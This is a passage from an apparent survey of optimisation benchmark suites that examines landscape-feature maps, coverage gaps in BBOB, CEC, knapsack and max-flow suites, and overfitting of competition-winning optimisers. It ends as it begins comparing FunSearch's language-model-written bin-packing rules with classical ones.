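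In two dimensions, 11% of the BBOB instances were uniquely hard for BFGS, compared with 25% of the new functions evolved to copy the features of BBOB instances. If the eight features captured everything relevant to BFGS, the two figures should have been similar. A function can evidently have nearly the same features and map position as a BBOB function and still be much harder for one algorithm, so a suite that filled the whole map could still miss important difficulties.

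### BBOB and the CEC sets on one map

Different groups designed the CEC and BBOB families, so the two might complement each other. Škvorc, Eftimov and Korošec (2020), in *Understanding the problem space in single-objective numerical optimization using exploratory landscape analysis*, developed a way to visualise how the problems in a benchmark set are distributed. They computed ELA features for several CEC sets and for BBOB, and mapped them with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. Lang and Engelbrecht summarise the result as poor coverage by many of the CEC sets and by BBOB.

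An earlier study by Garden and Engelbrecht, which they also summarise, measured nine features and found that the CEC 2005 set and BBOB have similar distributions on some of them, and that functions within each suite are extremely similar. The agreement is more convincing because the study used different features and a different kind of map.

A t-SNE map is good evidence that two functions are similar but poor evidence of how many kinds of function a suite is missing. t-SNE does not preserve distances between separate groups, so the size of a gap means little, and the map has no outer boundary like the one in instance space analysis. "Poor coverage" here means that the functions bunch together or that their features take a limited range of values, and it cannot be expressed as a percentage of all possible functions.

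Other researchers have compared functions by how algorithms perform on them, not by their features. Lang and Engelbrecht describe two such studies. Christie and colleagues ran several versions of one algorithm, differential evolution, and found that many BBOB functions gave highly correlated results. Zhang and Halgamuge analysed many performance measures and found poor coverage by both BBOB and the CEC 2017 set. The broadest collection in their analysis consisted of problems common in the literature. The correlations in the differential evolution study are less surprising because closely related algorithms tend to perform poorly on the same functions. A more varied set of algorithms could have separated the functions better.

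Kononova and colleagues remark that the functions in such suites often cover a wide range of landscapes, which they say is why it is so hard to predict which algorithm will win on a BBOB function from results on the other 23. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but both can be true, because 24 functions can differ a great deal from one another and still leave most of a high-dimensional space empty.

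Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues trained models to predict algorithm performance from ELA features on one collection of problems and tested them on another, using BBOB and CEC collections among others. The models tended to predict well on the second collection when its features were statistically similar to those of the first. This supports using features to compare suites, and implies that results on one suite may be a poor guide to problems with different features.

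Kononova and colleagues note, however, that nobody has fully established whether algorithm selection based on ELA features carries over from one class of problems to another. If a selector fails on a new class, the failure alone does not show whether its training problems were too narrow or the features omit something that determines which algorithm performs best.

The usual way of checking features is also lenient. Muñoz and Smith-Miles, for example, report that models using their eight features had an error rate of only 3–4% when predicting whether an algorithm would succeed on a BBOB instance. But the data contained 30 versions of every function, so the models had almost always been trained on other versions of the same function. Kononova and colleagues warn that this kind of test may be so easy that a couple of features are enough for almost perfect algorithm selection.

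### Suites with several objectives

Some problems have several objectives, such as minimising both the weight and the price of a part. These problems usually have no single best solution, only a set of trade-offs in which improving one objective worsens another. *Informing Multiobjective Optimization Benchmark Construction Through Instance Space Analysis* (Yap, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2022) maps the suites that researchers use for such problems, including the general-purpose suites ZDT, DTLZ and WFG.

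The collection had 1,314 instances. Besides the default suites, it included 600 instances made by varying the parameters of the ZDT, DTLZ and WFG functions, and others found by searching for instances that were hard for particular algorithms. Yap and colleagues computed 35 features, some new, and kept ten. They ran six evolutionary algorithms 30 times on each instance and called a result good if it was within 1% of the best.

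Problems from the same suite tended to cluster, and the three general-purpose suites covered little of the map. Varying the parameters spread out the DTLZ and WFG problems but hardly changed ZDT. The map had empty regions at the top, on the left and at the bottom right. One would expect the region on the left to contain problems whose objectives improve together, and the one on the right to contain problems whose objectives conflict strongly. The gap on the right is more worrying for users because, as Yap and colleagues note, practical problems typically have conflicting objectives.

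At least one gap came partly from the choice of suites. Yap and colleagues had left out LSMOP, an existing suite, because it was meant for problems with very many variables. When they added its 30-variable problems, the two-objective versions landed towards the bottom right, so a published suite could already produce problems of that kind.

The researchers also added new functions designed to reach the empty regions. The footprint of one algorithm, MOEA/D, then grew from 31.0% to 45.1% of the area that the instances occupied, so the older suites had understated the range of problems on which it does well. IBEA still had the largest footprint. As with the knapsack problem, the new instances changed the assessment of an algorithm's strengths but not the overall winner.

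Yap and colleagues did not test how sensitive the map is to the instances and features they chose, and they warn that adding many new instances in one area could bias the map. Adding different instances might have enlarged another algorithm's footprint.

### How much depends on the sample

A feature is an estimate, so another random sample of the same function gives a slightly different value. Lang and Engelbrecht call a feature robust if this variation is small. They propose repeating the sampling at increasing sizes until a statistical test shows that the variation has stabilised. They used robust features to assemble a suite with better coverage. An earlier study found that 50 points per variable are enough to classify BBOB functions by how many broad funnels they have, but Lang and Engelbrecht caution that this may not be enough for other properties.

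Muñoz and Smith-Miles used 1,000 points per variable, twenty times as many, but even this sample quickly becomes sparse as the number of variables grows. For two variables, it has 2,000 points, about as many as a grid with 45 values per variable. For 20 variables, it has 20,000 points, while a grid with only two values per variable would need more than a million. Such a sparse sample can easily miss narrow valleys and small basins, and different functions then have similar features.

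The findings on coverage are therefore most reliable for functions with few variables. With many variables, crowding on the map may mean either that the functions are alike or that the sample is too sparse to tell them apart. Adding functions would help only if the functions are alike.

### How far are the functions from real problems?

A few studies compare real problems with BBOB. Long, van Stein and colleagues (2022) analysed ten automotive crashworthiness problems, which involve designing car structures that behave well in a collision. The ELA features of these problems were clearly distinct from those of the BBOB functions.

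Researchers disagree about whether clustering problems, which are common in machine learning, resemble the BBOB functions. The task in clustering is to place a given number of centres so that each data point is close to one of them. With three centres and two-dimensional data, the optimiser has to choose six numbers. Muñoz and Smith-Miles placed clustering problems from 18 datasets on their second map and concluded that their features do not seem very different from those of BBOB. *A Standardized Benchmark Set of Clustering Problem Instances for Comparing Black-Box Optimizers* (2025) reports that its clustering problems resemble one another but differ from most BBOB functions, both in algorithm performance and in landscape features.

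The methods differ enough to explain this. Muñoz and Smith-Miles used two coordinates that retain about half the variation in eight features, so problems that appear close together on the map may differ widely in ways it does not show. The 2025 comparison used 4,096 sample points and kept nearly all the available features, which avoids that loss of information but gives weight to features that may not affect any algorithm. Its finding on performance is stronger evidence that the clustering problems are different, because it does not depend on the features. However, the comparison used only one version of each BBOB function, and features vary widely between versions.

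The distance also depends on the application. Tuning a machine-learning program's settings, for example, can produce landscapes that resemble those of some BBOB functions, and optimisers then perform similarly on both.

Most real problems can't be put on such a map. Kononova and colleagues cite a poll in which practitioners described 45 real problems. For about 80% of these, many important properties were unknown, such as whether the function was continuous. For 40%, nobody knew the range of the objective values, and for 20%, nobody knew even one solution that satisfied the constraints. A large share of the problems allowed fewer than 1,000 evaluations. At 1,000 points per variable, computing the features of a problem with ten variables takes 10,000 evaluations, ten times that limit, before optimisation begins. Studies that compare real problems with BBOB are therefore likely to favour those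 that can be evaluated many times, either directly or through a substitute.

Kononova and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 that takes this difficulty into account. They called for a curated collection of test problems inspired by real ones, and for a shared database of how algorithms perform on them. A user would find the nearest match for a new problem by describing it with properties that need no evaluations, such as the number and type of variables, the constraints, the noise and the available budget. The proposal covers problems that the ELA studies cannot, but it assumes that problems with similar descriptions also favour the same algorithms, which Kononova and colleagues list as a key open question.

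## Is a well-covered suite a representative one?

Maps have revealed empty regions in suites for knapsack problems, continuous functions and problems with several objectives. An empty region counts against a suite only if instances can exist there, somebody needs to solve them, and algorithms behave differently on them than on the instances already in the suite. A suite can also look well covered and still lack the instances that matter, because a map shows only differences in the features used to build it.

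### Coverage is not a target distribution

Suppose that someone divides a map into regions. Let g₁ be an algorithm's mean optimality gap in region 1, and w₁ the share of a user's own instances that fall there, and so on for the other regions. The mean gap the user should expect is

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

A benchmark can supply the g values, but the weights can come only from the user's own instances. A suite that covers the instance space evenly gives every region the same weight. Users' instances are rarely spread that way, so the suite can still rank two algorithms wrongly for a particular user.

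The formula also shows that an empty region harms only users who give it positive weight. With no instances in the region, its g is unknown, and reweighting the other results cannot replace it.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz want more than coverage from a suite. They think it should contain both synthetic and realistic instances, and they recommend checking where the real ones lie on the map. They fill the rest of the map to stress-test algorithms under every possible condition, which is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what an algorithm will face than to someone who solves one kind of problem every day.

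A gap in coverage can matter for one inference and not for another, as shortest-path problems show. *Graph Instance Landscapes* (Gholami Shiri, Krminac and colleagues, 2026) describes random graphs, geometric graphs (which link points that lie close together) and real road networks by the same 17 features. The three suites hardly overlap, which is a good reason not to choose a route planner from results on random graphs. But filling the gap between random graphs and road networks would do little for anyone planning car journeys, because a random graph with 10,000 points and a link probability of 0.2 has about 10 million links, while none of the 25 European city networks in the study has more than 21,232.

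The alternative is to build a suite for one domain. In *Challenges of ELA-guided Function Evolution using Genetic Programming*, Long, Kalkreuth and colleagues (2023) contrast this aim with covering the whole space. They want functions that are quick to evaluate and resemble one engineering problem that is slow to evaluate, so that engineers can choose and configure an algorithm on the substitutes. They tested the approach by evolving formulas to match the landscape features of each of the 24 BBOB functions. The search did not always find satisfactory functions. A function can match the measured features without having the intended overall shape, and the researchers suspect that giving all features equal weight is part of the problem.

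It is hard to judge whether a suite resembles real use, even when its makers aim for realism. *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026) used a language model to write test problems that were meant to be realistic. The researchers were confident that the problems' structures (their variables, objectives and constraints) were reasonable, but much less confident about the data that filled them in, and they found it difficult to propose an objective measure of realism. An instance-space map can't provide that measure unless real instances are placed on it.

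### The boundary moves with the suite

The software normally draws the outer boundary from the lowest and highest feature values in the collection. If every graph in a suite has a density between 0.4 and 0.6, the boundary stops at those values and the suite seems to fill the whole range. Adding one graph with density 0.9 raises the upper limit to 0.9, and the original graphs then fill only 40% of the range, although they haven't changed. With the theoretical limits of 0 and 1, they fill 20%.

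This matters most when people use coverage to decide whether they have tested enough. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, applied instance space analysis to simulated driving scenarios and proposed the percentage of the space covered as a measure of test adequacy. They set the boundary of the space from the minimum and maximum feature values, and the features include the intensity of rain and fog. If the scenarios included no heavy rain, the boundary would not extend to heavy rain, and the percentage would overstate how thorough the testing had been.

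The software also excludes combinations of extreme values that contradict strong correlations, but a correlation may reflect only what people have chosen to generate. If all the large graphs in the literature happen to be sparse, the software will treat "large and dense" as implausible and leave it outside the boundary, so the map will not show the lack of such graphs as a gap.

Theoretical limits avoid both problems for features such as density, but many features, such as the number of courses in a timetable, have no natural upper limit. Theoretical limits can also allow combinations of feature values that no instance can have.

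Even a region that instances can reach may not be worth filling. *Enhanced instance space analysis for the maximum flow problem* (Alipour, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2022) reports wide empty strips along the bottom and right edges of its map. Tiny networks would fall there, but every algorithm solves those in almost no time, so the researchers had no reason to add them. The gaps along the other edges were more serious, but filling them would have required more of the largest networks, for which the researchers lacked storage and computing time.

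A coverage percentage therefore means little on its own. It is more useful for comparing two suites within the same fixed boundary, because any error in the boundary then affects both.

### Features chosen for today's algorithms

According to *Algorithm Instance Footprint* (2023), the features on a map are those that best predict performance on average across the portfolio. If years of development on a suite have made a field's algorithms similar, the map will show the differences between instances that matter to those algorithms and may omit others.

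The knapsack solver COMBO, for example, divides out any common factor of the weights. If every solver in a portfolio did this, a common factor would hardly affect running times, and the software would probably discard a feature that recorded it. A suite with no instances whose weights share a factor would then show no gap on the map. Someone who later wrote a solver without this step would discover its weakness on those instances only by accident.

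Changing the algorithm portfolio can alter conclusions even when the problems stay the same. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) reports experiments on blends of BBOB functions, in which a model used each problem's features to choose an algorithm for it. With 22 algorithms, this almost never beat using the single best algorithm throughout, partly because that algorithm was very strong. With the portfolio reduced to four and enough evaluations, it often gave at least a small gain. The same problems could thus appear to need different methods when tested with four algorithms but not with 22.

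A map also depends on how many evaluations the researcher allows. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026), a tournament of optimisers for software engineering tasks, criticises work on algorithm selection and instance space analysis for leaving out this budget. An algorithm that starts quickly and then stalls could have a large footprint at 100 evaluations and none at 10,000.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz's reply to the general objection is to repeat the analysis with new algorithms and features. This process can settle for a given portfolio, but they accept that it restarts whenever someone tests a new algorithm. The features do change in practice. For maximum flow, the software selected five features from the first collection of networks and six after the researchers added more networks.

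This reply works for algorithms that somebody can run, but not for methods that, on Hooker's account, researchers abandoned because they did badly on the standard instances. Researchers could reduce the problem with little effort by including old and unfashionable methods, even uncompetitive ones, and by checking coverage on all the candidate features as well as the selected ones. Alipour and colleagues left out Dinic's 1970 algorithm because it could not compete with the other four, which is sensible for recommending a solver but less so for finding out what a suite lacks.

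### What two dimensions hide

On the timetabling map, the weights of two features, room options (0.7188, 1.1367) and slack (0.6715, 1.0739), point in almost the same direction. Raising room options by one standard deviation and lowering slack by 1.07 standard deviations therefore has almost no effect on the position:

| Change to an instance | Shift in z₁ | Shift in z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Room options up by 1 | +0.72 | +1.14 |
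| Slack down by 1.07 | −0.72 | −1.15 |
| Both | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Together, the two changes move the instance by √(1² + 1.07²) = 1.46 units in the seven-feature space but by only about 0.01 on the map. Slack is the feature that separates the two timetabling algorithms when teacher conflicts are few, so a difference that barely shows on the map could determine which algorithm is better. The two-dimensional map hides five independent directions of change like this one, and a three-dimensional map of the same features would still hide four.

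In the projection's defence, the software chooses it so that the features and the algorithms' performance follow straight-line trends across the map as closely as possible. But it fits those trends to the collected instances, so feature combinations that are rare among them have little influence. Timetables with more spare seats probably also have more suitable rooms for each course, so few existing instances may combine few spare seats with many suitable rooms. A coverage check should notice an instance with this unusual combination, but the map would place it beside ordinary timetables. The map is therefore better evidence of gaps than of coverage. An empty region means that no instance has any of the feature combinations that project there, but instances may fill a region while leaving most of its combinations untested.

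Measuring distances between instances in the full feature space removes this problem, but the features may still not capture what affects the algorithms. Gholami Shiri and colleagues grouped graphs using all 17 features, then compared pairs of ten-graph sets that had different generator settings but fell in the same group. They tested whether four shortest-path algorithms had the same distribution of running times on both sets. The difference was statistically significant in 40 of 48 comparisons.

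This result is weaker evidence against the features than it sounds. In one group, all the graphs had a link probability of 0.5, but their sizes ranged from 500 to 2,000 points. The largest had about 16 times as many links as the smallest, so the larger graphs naturally took longer. They ended up in the same group because density affects more of the features than size does. The result shows that graphs with similar features, weighted equally, can differ greatly in difficulty. It does not show that the best algorithm differs between them, which is what someone choosing an algorithm needs to know.

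### When crowded instances distort the map

Overrepresented types of instance distort the choice of features, the projection and the classifiers, and filling sparse areas does not fix this. When Alipour and colleagues roughly tripled their collection of networks to fill gaps in the maximum flow map, crowding in some areas became a major problem.

Their correction removes instances that add no information. It compares each pair of networks in the full feature space, not on the map, and has three possible outcomes:

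- If the networks are further apart than a threshold θ, the procedure keeps both.
- If they are closer than θ and the same algorithms do well on both, it discards one as redundant.
- If they are closer than θ but different algorithms do well on them, it keeps both, because the disagreement suggests that the features have missed something.

A large threshold θ leaves evenly spaced instances but may leave very few, while a small one leaves the crowding in place. Alipour and colleagues measured evenness by the variation in nearest-neighbour distances relative to their mean, and chose the smallest θ that made the collection acceptably even. They ran the procedure before selecting features and again afterwards, since dropping features changes all the distances. The procedure cut the number of networks sharply.

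Of the networks the procedure kept, 37% were kept because they lay close to another network on which different algorithms did well. The researchers concluded that the selected features were still imperfect. But part of the disagreement between neighbouring networks arises because two of the four algorithms behave very similarly. An algorithm counted as good only if its time was within 5% of the fastest, so small differences in time could change which algorithms qualified.

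Crowding is a defect in how the map is built, but in this case correcting it did not change the overall winner. Pseudo_Hi_FIFO, which the first map had already recommended for most of the space, was good on 75% of the remaining networks, compared with 24% for the next best algorithm.

Thinning can make a suite less representative. If a carrier's daily orders are nearly identical, the procedure would discard most of them. The remaining instances would better cover the range of possible problems, but they would be less typical of the ones the carrier meets. Alipour and colleagues suggest preferring the real instance when a real and a synthetic one are redundant, which keeps real cases in the suite but doesn't preserve their frequency. Someone who wants to estimate average performance should keep the original frequencies as weights.

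### Other ways to measure coverage

Alipour and colleagues say that judging coverage by eye is slightly subjective, and suggest dividing the map into equal bins and counting the instances in each. That would make judgements easier to repeat, but the counts still wouldn't show any differences between instances that the projection hides.

Another option is to drop features and compare instances by how algorithms perform on them. *FINALLY* (2026), a system that recommends datasets for testing recommendation algorithms, treats each algorithm as an axis and each dataset as a point whose coordinates are the algorithms' scores. It selects datasets using distances between the full lists of scores and uses a two-dimensional picture only for inspection. This avoids choosing features and losing information in projection. But the method depends even more on the portfolio, because two very different datasets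 look identical if the current algorithms score the same on both. Placing a dataset also requires running every algorithm on it first, so the method can't be used to work out what kind of dataset belongs in an empty region.

A map can also be designed to put instances with the same best solver close together. Sim and Hart, in *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*, studied 950 travelling salesman instances and two solvers. Distances between instances in feature space barely correlated with differences in the solvers' performance. They then evolved formulas that turn the features into two coordinates, rewarding layouts in which neighbours had the same best solver or similar performance. On held-out instances, a simple classifier using the best of these layouts predicted the better solver 97% of the time, compared with 85% using principal component analysis.

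The gain is large, especially since always predicting the solver that won most often would already have been right for about 80% of the instances. But the layouts were harder for people to read, and some placed many instances at exactly the same point, which helps a classifier but makes the map useless for judging coverage. Sim and Hart compared their layouts with principal component analysis, not with the projection the Melbourne group now uses, so the improvement over the current method is unknown.

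*On the Structural (Dis)agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) compared four descriptions of 8,280 blends of BBOB functions. One used 62 hand-made landscape statistics, and the other three used between 32 and 50 numbers learned by neural networks. Grouping the problems separately under each description produced markedly different groups, and none of the four descriptions fully matched the performance of the two algorithm families tested.

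Learned features also depend on how the networks were trained. One of the three networks was trained to predict algorithm performance, so its features depend on a portfolio of algorithms, as those in instance space analysis do. All three were trained on randomly generated functions, which may not resemble users' problems. The disagreement between descriptions suggests trusting a gap more when it appears under several unrelated descriptions, since a gap that appears under only one may come from the description and not from the suite.

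### Can anyone predict performance in an empty region?

If features captured what matters, a model trained on existing instances could predict performance on a new kind of instance, and a gap in coverage would be less worrying. Several recent studies suggest that such models are much weaker than they appear in the usual tests. These tests use only new versions of functions the model was trained on, so it can do well by recognising the function without having learned how the function's shape affects an algorithm's performance. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025) demonstrates this flaw using uninformative features.

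Algorithm selection models have done poorly when tested on problems unlike those in their training data. According to Gjorgjieva and colleagues, Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues (2025) compared models built on hand-made and learned features, and none beat the single best solver on such problems. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) reports a similar failure. When the researchers held out whole functions, the median R² of the predictions was −0.16 or lower in every condition, which is worse than always predicting the average (an R² of 0).

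According to the same study, diverse instances may not be enough because performance can correlate with information that the algorithms ignore. For example, adding 100 to every score does not affect an algorithm that only compares the scores of candidate solutions. If the hard functions in a suite happen to have high scores, a model may learn that high scores mean difficulty, and it will then fail on an easy function with high scores. Adding more kinds of function may leave this accidental link in place. Breaking it may require instances that differ only in the ignored information, such as the same function with its scores shifted.

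These results may not hold for knapsack or timetabling maps, because they concern continuous problems and the shortcut study tested one set of algorithms on ten-variable functions. They still weaken the case for filling gaps in a map by predicting performance. To learn how algorithms perform in a region without instances, researchers have to find or generate some and run the algorithms on them.

### Did tuning cause the gap?

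Even a real and important gap isn't proof that tuning caused it. Gholami Shiri and colleagues limit their conclusions to associations, and the same caution applies to every map that compares features with performance after the fact.

Habit alone can leave part of the instance space with few test instances. Alipour and colleagues note that earlier maximum flow studies used networks whose number of nodes was a power of two, and that some generators fixed the capacities of the links, although capacity can matter more than size. Such gaps can appear without any algorithm being tuned. Cost, secrecy about commercial data and a designer's wish to isolate one difficulty can also cause them.

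Most of the networks in Alipour and colleagues' study come from generators that were designed to challenge two older families of algorithms, before the pseudoflow family, which includes Pseudo_Hi_FIFO, existed. Alipour and colleagues think that the networks are probably not hard enough for pseudoflow algorithms, which would help to explain why Pseudo_Hi_FIFO does so well. If they are right, the suite's history has biased the comparison in favour of the newer algorithm, even though nobody tuned it to the suite. Hooker predicted the opposite, that standard instances favour established methods. But the pseudoflow approach may simply be better. Generators that target its weaknesses would help to distinguish between the two explanations, although they would be biased against it by design.

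Dated instances would provide better evidence if researchers compared batches instead of whole suites. A suite that only gains instances can't lose coverage, so its total coverage may rise while each new batch becomes narrower. Researchers would draw equal numbers of instances from each period, place them on one map with fixed features and a fixed boundary, and compare the spread. They would also need to know which other instances each batch could have included. If a generator produces a wide range of instances but only a narrow part of that range is published, selection has taken place. A narrow generator, however, could explain a narrow batch without any selection by results.

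Another test would compare suites with different histories of use. BBOB has not changed since 2009, so it could serve as a fixed reference for the CEC sets, which their organisers revise repeatedly. If successive CEC sets moved towards functions that the previous contest's leading entrants solved well, that would support selection, while movement away from them would support drift towards hardness. Either shift could have other causes, because the organisers change and reuse old functions for many reasons. Stronger evidence would come from several pairs of suites for the same kind of problem, each pair starting with similar coverage but with one suite heavily used and the other neglected.

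Researchers can test whether a gap matters by collecting new real instances without looking at algorithm results first. Maximum flow research is short of such data, since only one of the 17 network families that Alipour and colleagues used is real, and it comes from computer vision.

If the new instances fall where the suite has few instances, the suite is unrepresentative for those users, whatever the cause. Finding the cause also requires comparing algorithms developed before the suite became standard with those developed after. If the later algorithms keep their lead on the new instances, the suite may still have a gap, but there is no sign that developing algorithms on the suite harmed them.

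## Do methods tuned on one suite keep their lead on other instances?

An overfitted method's lead over older competitors shrinks on instances that nobody used to develop it. Researchers have looked for overfitting in optimisers that people improved over years of competitions, and in packing rules and optimisers that a program designed by testing thousands of versions. The competition optimisers show a little overfitting and some real progress. Most of the automatically designed methods do well on new instances of the kind used to design them but lose their lead on other kinds, and one is far worse than a textbook rule.

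### Ten years after the 2005 competition

IPOP-CMA-ES, a close relative of BIPOP-CMA-ES that uses more candidate points after each restart, clearly won the 2005 CEC competition. *Since CEC 2005 competition on real-parameter optimisation* (García-Martínez, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017) compared it with each of five methods published in a leading journal between 2009 and 2011, to check whether later methods had improved on it. The comparison used all 25 functions of the 2005 set, with 10, 30 and 50 variables.

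They used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the functions by the size of the difference between two methods. Each method's score is the sum of the ranks of the functions on which it did better. The ranks from 1 to 25 add up to 325, so 325–0 means that one method was better on all 25 functions. The table gives the score for IPOP-CMA-ES first. It also includes SHADE, a 2013 method that they tested later in the study.

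| Method | Published | 10 variables | 30 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-PSO | 2009 | 278–22 | 286.5–38.5 | 276–24 |
| DEGL | 2009 | 325–0 | 277–48 | 276–49 |
| SADE | 2009 | 263–37 | 217–83 | 205–120 |
| JADE | 2009 | 298–27 | 216.5–108.5 | 217–108 |
| OLPSO | 2011 | 310–15 | 325–0 | 281–44 |
| SHADE | 2013 | 221–104 | 184.5–140.5 | 134.5–190.5 |

None of the five journal methods overtook the 2005 winner at any size, and all five were significantly worse with 10 variables. With 30 and 50 variables, SADE and JADE were not significantly different from the winner. SHADE was slightly ahead with 50 variables, but not significantly.

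This looks like overfitting, because the journal had published these methods as improvements. None of the five papers had used the whole 2005 set. DEGL's paper did compare it with IPOP-CMA-ES, but on other functions, and its results contradict the 325–0 defeat in the table.

The experiment can't rule out two simpler explanations, though. IPOP-CMA-ES had won its title on exactly these functions, which may have given it an advantage. Most of the papers had also compared their methods mainly with close relatives. García-Martínez and colleagues drew a network of which methods each paper had used as rivals. It split into two communities, and only three methods had been compared with rivals from the other community. A method that only has to beat its relatives can get published without being especially good on any suite.

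García-Martínez and colleagues also describe one clear line of progress. SHADE improved on JADE, and L-SHADE improved on SHADE by shrinking its population of candidate solutions during the search. Each paper showed a statistically significant gain over advanced algorithms, including the previous version. L-SHADE won the 2014 competition, and versions of it won in 2015 and 2016.

### Competition winners on one another's suites

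A CEC competition usually ranks only that year's entrants, so a list of winners doesn't show whether the later ones are better. *Analysis among winners of different IEEE CEC competitions on Real-parameters Optimization* (Molina, Moreno-García and Herrera, 2017) ran ten methods on the 2013, 2014 and 2015 suites. Eight were leading entrants from those competitions. The others were IPOP-CMA-ES and GA-MPC, which won a 2011 competition on real-world problems.

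For each function, the researchers ranked the ten methods from 1 (best) to 10. The table shows the mean ranks of six methods, averaged over problems with 10, 30 and 50 variables.

| Method | Result in its own competition | 2013 suite | 2014 suite | 2015 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOP-CMA-ES | Won in 2005 | 5.98 | 5.43 | 6.92 |
| GA-MPC | Won in 2011 (real-world problems) | 7.98 | 7.73 | 7.93 |
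| ICMAES-ILS | Won in 2013 | 4.90 | 4.56 | 5.53 |
| L-SHADE | Won in 2014 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 5.21 |
| GaAPPADE | Second in 2014 | 4.68 | 5.84 | 2.84 |
| SPS-L-SHADE-EIG | Won in 2015 | 4.52 | 4.60 | 2.98 |

The clearest sign of overfitting is in the last row. SPS-L-SHADE-EIG is a modified L-SHADE that its developers tuned separately for each number of variables. The 2015 rules, unlike earlier ones, let entrants tune their parameters for each problem. The method ranks 2.2 places ahead of L-SHADE on the 2015 suite but slightly behind it on the other two. Molina and colleagues attribute its 2015 win to this tuning. The tuning did little harm on the older suites, where the method still ranks near the top.

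However, GaAPPADE did as well as SPS-L-SHADE-EIG on the 2015 suite without any tuning for it, and better than it had done on the suite from its own competition. Some of the 2015 winner's lead may therefore come from the suite itself, which has only 15 functions and so gives each one a lot of weight.

L-SHADE is a better example of a lead that carries over. It ranks ahead of IPOP-CMA-ES by 1.7 places on the 2013 suite, 1.3 on the 2014 suite and 1.7 on the 2015 suite, which did not exist when its makers entered it in the 2014 competition. However, the 2015 functions are rather similar to those of 2014, so the 2015 result is evidence of transfer only to new but similar functions.

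GA-MPC came last on all three suites at all three sizes. Molina and colleagues suggest that the 2011 real-world problems it won on are very different from the artificial functions. They did not run the other methods on the 2011 problems, so their results don't show whether the winners on artificial functions would do equally badly there.

### Does tuning matter as much as the choice of suite?

In *Computational results for an automatically tuned CMA-ES with increasing population size*, Liao, Montes de Oca and Stützle (2012) automatically tuned the 2005 winner's parameters on functions outside the 2005 set. The tuned version was significantly better than the default on the 2005 set. Tuning can thus find settings that are better in general, even for a method that was already the best on the suite.

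The choice of suite seems to have a larger effect. *Performance evaluation of automatically tuned continuous optimizers on different benchmark sets* (Liao, Molina and Stützle, 2015) compared seven optimisers on two suites and found that changing the suite altered their ranking far more than tuning them did. García-Martínez and colleagues cite it for the finding that BIPOP-CMA-ES performs poorly on problems with many variables, even after tuning.

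A competition's rules, as well as its test functions, affect how methods rank. Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*, distinguish two formats: one gives every method the same number of evaluations and ranks them by the best solution found, and the other sets a target value and ranks them by how quickly they reach it. In the first format, the ranking also depends on the number of evaluations allowed.

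Chekuri, Ramarao and Prashanth (2026), in *REMBGO for Evaluation-Limited Optimization*, needed to tune the controller of a device that compensates for the electrical disturbance from an arc furnace. Each evaluation was a slow simulation, so they were limited to 1,040 per run. They modified an existing optimiser, EMBGO, to work better with few evaluations, and tested the new version, REMBGO, on the CEC 2022 functions with the same limit.

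REMBGO's advantage over its parent on those functions came mostly at small allowances, as its makers intended. They then used both optimisers to tune two types of controller, and ran the resulting controllers on 20 simulated furnace patterns that had not been used in the tuning. REMBGO's controllers were better than its parent's for one type and worse for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The test gives no sign that the gain on the benchmark carried over, though it included only one tuned setting per optimiser and controller type, so it could easily have missed a small real advantage.

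### Optima at the centre

Many classical test functions happen to have their lowest point at zero, in the middle of the search box. Some methods benefit from this because they tend to move their candidates towards the middle, so they will find that point even if they make no use of the function's values.

REMBGO contains a move that shows how this can happen. It takes a candidate x in a box with lower limit l and upper limit u, draws a random number β between 0.3 and 0.7, and tries

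x′ = x + β(l + u − 2x).

In a box that runs from −100 to 100, l + u is 0, so x′ = (1 − 2β)x. The factor 1 − 2β lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the new candidate is at most 40% as far from the centre as the old one. Ten such moves in a row bring a candidate from a distance of 100 to about 0.01 or less, because 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001. This looks like excellent optimisation if the optimum is at the centre, but the same moves carry candidates away from an optimum at 60.

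REMBGO's results aren't necessarily an artefact of this, since the move accounts for only a tenth of its trials and CEC organisers generally shift their functions away from the centre. The problem lies in studies that use the classical functions unshifted. *Randomness as Reference* (2025), which cites a 2022 critique by Kudela, argues that optima at or near the centre are common in both classical and modern benchmarks, and that they have helped many supposedly "novel" search methods to emerge without real innovation.

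Other regularities can have the same effect. *Randomness as Reference* gives the example of the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley that people often use as a hard test. In two variables it is

f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)².

The Rosenbrock function, a well-known hard test problem, is a sum of two squares with a minimum value of zero, which suits the Gauss–Newton method for minimising sums of squares. Each step replaces the terms inside the squares, 1 − x and 10(y − x²), with straight-line approximations and finds the point where both are zero. The first term is already a straight line, so the first step sets x = 1 from any starting point. The second step sets y = 1, which is the optimum. The method may not do as well on problems without this structure.

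Shifting a function may not be enough if all the shifts are alike. In *BLADE*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that even in BBOB the locations of the optima are not diverse enough. Their collection for testing optimisers written by language models uses two variants of BBOB with optima spread at random over the whole search box. They worry that a language model could otherwise succeed by remembering the functions or by starting the search in a favourable place.

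Centre bias is easier to detect than most kinds of overfitting, since one only has to move the optimum and rerun the method. It is also always a fault, because users who knew that their optimum was at the centre of the box would not need an optimiser.

### Packing rules written by a language model

Automated design makes overfitting more likely because a computer can try far more versions of a method than a person can. The best-studied case is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented in *Nature* in December 2023. A language model writes many versions of a short program, an evaluator runs each one on training instances, and the model builds new versions from the best ones.

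One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing, where each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives. FunSearch evolves a program that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The textbook rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room.

*Beyond the Hype* compares five rules written by language models with five classical ones. FunSearch produced three of the five:

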